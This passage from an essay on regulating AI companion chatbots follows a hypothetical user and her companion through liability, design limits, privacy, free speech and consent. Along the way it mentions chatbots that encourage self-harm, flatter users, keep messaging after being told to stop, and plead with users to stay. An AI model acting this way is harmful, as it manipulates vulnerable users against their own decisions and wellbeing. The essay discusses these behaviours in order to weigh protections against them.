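Marta would probably struggle to win such a case. She would have to show that Wren caused her isolation, even though her friends moved away the same year. She would also have to show that isolation is an injury, a word the model bill doesn't define. A 2026 report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state's legislature, found little evidence so far of general causal links between design features and emotional harm. Liability is more promising where a court can read messages in which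 a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt herself.

The model bill leaves existing legal defences in place, so where state law allows it, Wren's maker might argue that Marta knowingly accepted the risk. Her test answers would be good evidence for the company. Strict liability could also lead companies to turn away the users most likely to be harmed, who may have the least support elsewhere.

A state can bring a broader case than a single user. Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the company used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors.

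### Limits on design

Lawmakers could also regulate specific features. The Virginia commission suggests break reminders every two hours, a summary of use after each session, and a ban on designs that make leaving harder than staying. By default, chatbots would flatter less, avoid simulated empathy and refuse romantic conversation. Adults could create an account and turn on the intimate features.

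Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, recommends banning chatbots from simulating human presence or encouraging users to isolate themselves. She also recommends requiring "time-based downshifts", which make a chatbot less engaging as a conversation goes on.

Under these rules, Marta would start with a plainer Wren and could choose the affectionate version. After two hours she would see a reminder, and in the third hour Wren's replies might get shorter and include fewer questions. When she said goodnight, Wren would say goodnight back, and the app would show her how long she had talked. The company wouldn't have to decide whether she was dependent to do any of this.

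It is unclear how much these measures would help. Marta could dismiss the reminder in a second, and a downshift might only annoy her. The commission accepts that legislators would be using untested solutions. It still recommends acting, partly because voluntary promises by social media companies did little and years passed while researchers lacked data. It also proposes reviewing the results after one year, which seems sensible given how much is guesswork.

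### What users say they want

For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. The participants used general chatbots rather than companion apps, although one man had built a romantic partner in ChatGPT.

Participants liked being able to talk at any hour, cheaply and without feeling judged, but many were unhappy with how the chatbots behaved. One wished the chatbot "would fight with me a little bit more", and several had written their own instructions to stop the flattery. Others wanted conversations to come to a natural end. When one participant told the chatbot to stop asking questions, it sent another message promising not to bother them.

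The man with the romantic partner sometimes talked to her for hours. When he cut back, he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" and thought of it as an addiction. But when OpenAI changed the model behind his partner, he was distressed and tried to rebuild her on another platform. A law that protected him by removing her would have caused him a similar loss.

Participants in a study by Vecchione and colleagues generally knew they were talking to software, and many recognised the risks. They carried on because other support was expensive, unavailable or embarrassing to ask for. The researchers conclude that these people lacked options, which a disclosure can't supply. They also object that users had to protect themselves, often while upset, by writing instructions and setting their own time limits. The sample was small and perhaps unusually reflective, and the researchers say they began the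 study believing existing rules were inadequate.

Many of the people who talked to the companion Day also wanted more control. An easy exit and less flattery fit these wishes quite well, but a ban on affectionate chatbots is much harder to reconcile with them.

### Paternalism

In their forthcoming article *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) argue that a companion has to be somewhat human-like to be a companion at all. Much of this likeness comes from language itself, so designers can't remove it completely. They add that most documented interactions are harmless and that people exercise their autonomy when they look for connection.

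They do distinguish human-likeness in general from designs that use it to mislead, such as a robot that lowers its eyes as if it had stopped watching while sensors elsewhere keep observing. They also suggest that a companion may not need to sigh or have an invented life story to connect with people. This is true, but Marta might enjoy hearing about Wren's childhood by the sea, and if she knows that Wren never had one, it is hard to see what a ban would protect her from.

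Limits on how long a user can talk to an AI companion are harder to defend than a rule that stops the companion from pleading when she says goodnight. Adults watch television for three hours a day without anyone's permission, and if the companion refused to talk to her after two hours, she might spend the third alone. A time limit overrides her judgment about her own good, while the rule against pleading helps her do what she has already decided to do. The objection that protection is paternalistic is therefore weak against rules that make it easy to leave, but quite strong against a duty to prevent dependence in someone who doesn't want the help.

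### Monitoring and free speech

A company that has to detect dependence has a reason to study its users' most private conversations. Teo and colleagues argue that some vulnerabilities emerge only as people talk to a companion, so checking Marta once at sign-up wouldn't be enough. But Senate Bill 963 would require companies to remove anything linking a conversation to a particular user before they analyse it, and to delete messages after 30 days in areas such as mental health support. A company that followed these rules could hardly notice that Marta had become dependent over a year.

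The bill by Winters and colleagues restricts profiling users, except for safety. The exception would let the company search for signs of dependence, and the same search could reveal who would pay most to keep talking. The bill bans using chat logs to target advertisements, but regulators would still have to check that the results of a safety search never reached the people who set prices.

The company can avoid much of this by counting Marta's hours, without reading what she writes, and then asking her how things are going. It would miss some people who are in trouble after twenty minutes a day, but that seems acceptable if everyone's conversations stay unread. Suicide risk is a stronger reason to scan messages, because the harm can be immediate and irreversible.

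In the United States, such rules may also conflict with freedom of speech. The Virginia commission describes an unresolved debate over whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, and whether users have a right to read it. A law that banned Wren from writing "I love you" to an adult would restrict particular words, and Marta could say that she wanted to hear them. A rule about how to close an account would be easier to defend. The commission's plainer default would be easier to defend than the ban but harder than the account rule, since adults could still switch the affectionate words on.

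### Three views of how much consent matters

People who accept some of these arguments can still disagree about what role remains for consent. The table lists three views and their implications.

| View | Companions | Therapy chatbots | Deadbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent is enough for competent adults | Marta may use any companion that is honest about itself and lets her leave, for as long as she likes | An adult may use an untested one if she knows it is untested | Rebecca may accept a risky deadbot, and Simon may refuse a safe one |
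| Consent counts, but only above a floor of safety | Wren may not beg her to stay, whatever she agrees to, but she may choose affection and long hours | The company must show that it works and handles crises acceptably, and then ask | The deadbot may not claim to be alive, and the company must ask each relative before any contact |
| Consent adds little once the product is safe | Marta needs no opt-in, just as she needs none for tap water | Regulators approve it, and people use it like a painkiller from a shop | The company may write to Simon if trials show that its messages do bereaved people no harm |

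Treating consent as enough respects Marta's right to make choices that others think foolish. But she would have to judge whether Wren handles emergencies properly and whether its maker has understated the risks, as well as whether she likes it. We don't expect people to test their own food for bacteria, and we don't think this insults their autonomy.

The view that consent adds little is more plausible than it may sound. If regulators had made Wren safe, its maker let Marta leave easily, and nobody was experimenting on her, she might learn little that mattered from a two-minute consent screen. She would still choose whether to use Wren, as people choose whether to read a novel, but nobody would need a formal record of her choice.

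This view fails for deadbots. Suppose Stay had perfected the deadbot of Henry. Trials with thousands of bereaved people find no dependence and no confused memories, and most participants say it helped. The deadbot sends one short, kind message a month. Simon still doesn't want it. A safety inspector could find nothing wrong with the messages, because they are objectionable only in that Simon doesn't want them and nobody asked him.

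Simon's decision also meets the conditions Richards and Hartzog set for valid digital consent. He faces it once, can easily imagine a message in his father's voice, and has every reason to take the decision seriously. He doesn't need to understand algorithms to know he would rather be left alone. This is much the kind of veto O'Neill values, and it is why mutual consent requires the company to ask him first.

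Consent also matters in less dramatic cases. A clinic might offer a chatbot that trials have found as good as its therapists, but a patient might still want to tell a person about her divorce. Marta might be happy for Wren to remember her worries but not want researchers to read them, even with her name removed. No safety standard can settle these choices, because they depend on what the person wants.

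It seems best to combine consent with minimum safety standards, which should be stricter where users are less able to judge the product for themselves. The standards should be high for therapy chatbots, because a user in danger relies on the product and has no good way to test it beforehand. They could be lower for companions, covering crises, manipulation and known risks, since how much affection or company a user wants is largely a matter of taste. A deadbot, which simulates a dead person, should be barred from pretending to be alive, but whether it may write to someone at all should depend on that person's consent.

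The danger is that companies will use consent to argue for weak minimum protections. They could say that Marta chose the affectionate version and must accept what came with it. That would be fair if she ended up spending three hours a day on it, which she enjoys and her friends find odd, but not if she suffered a harm that the company already knew about.
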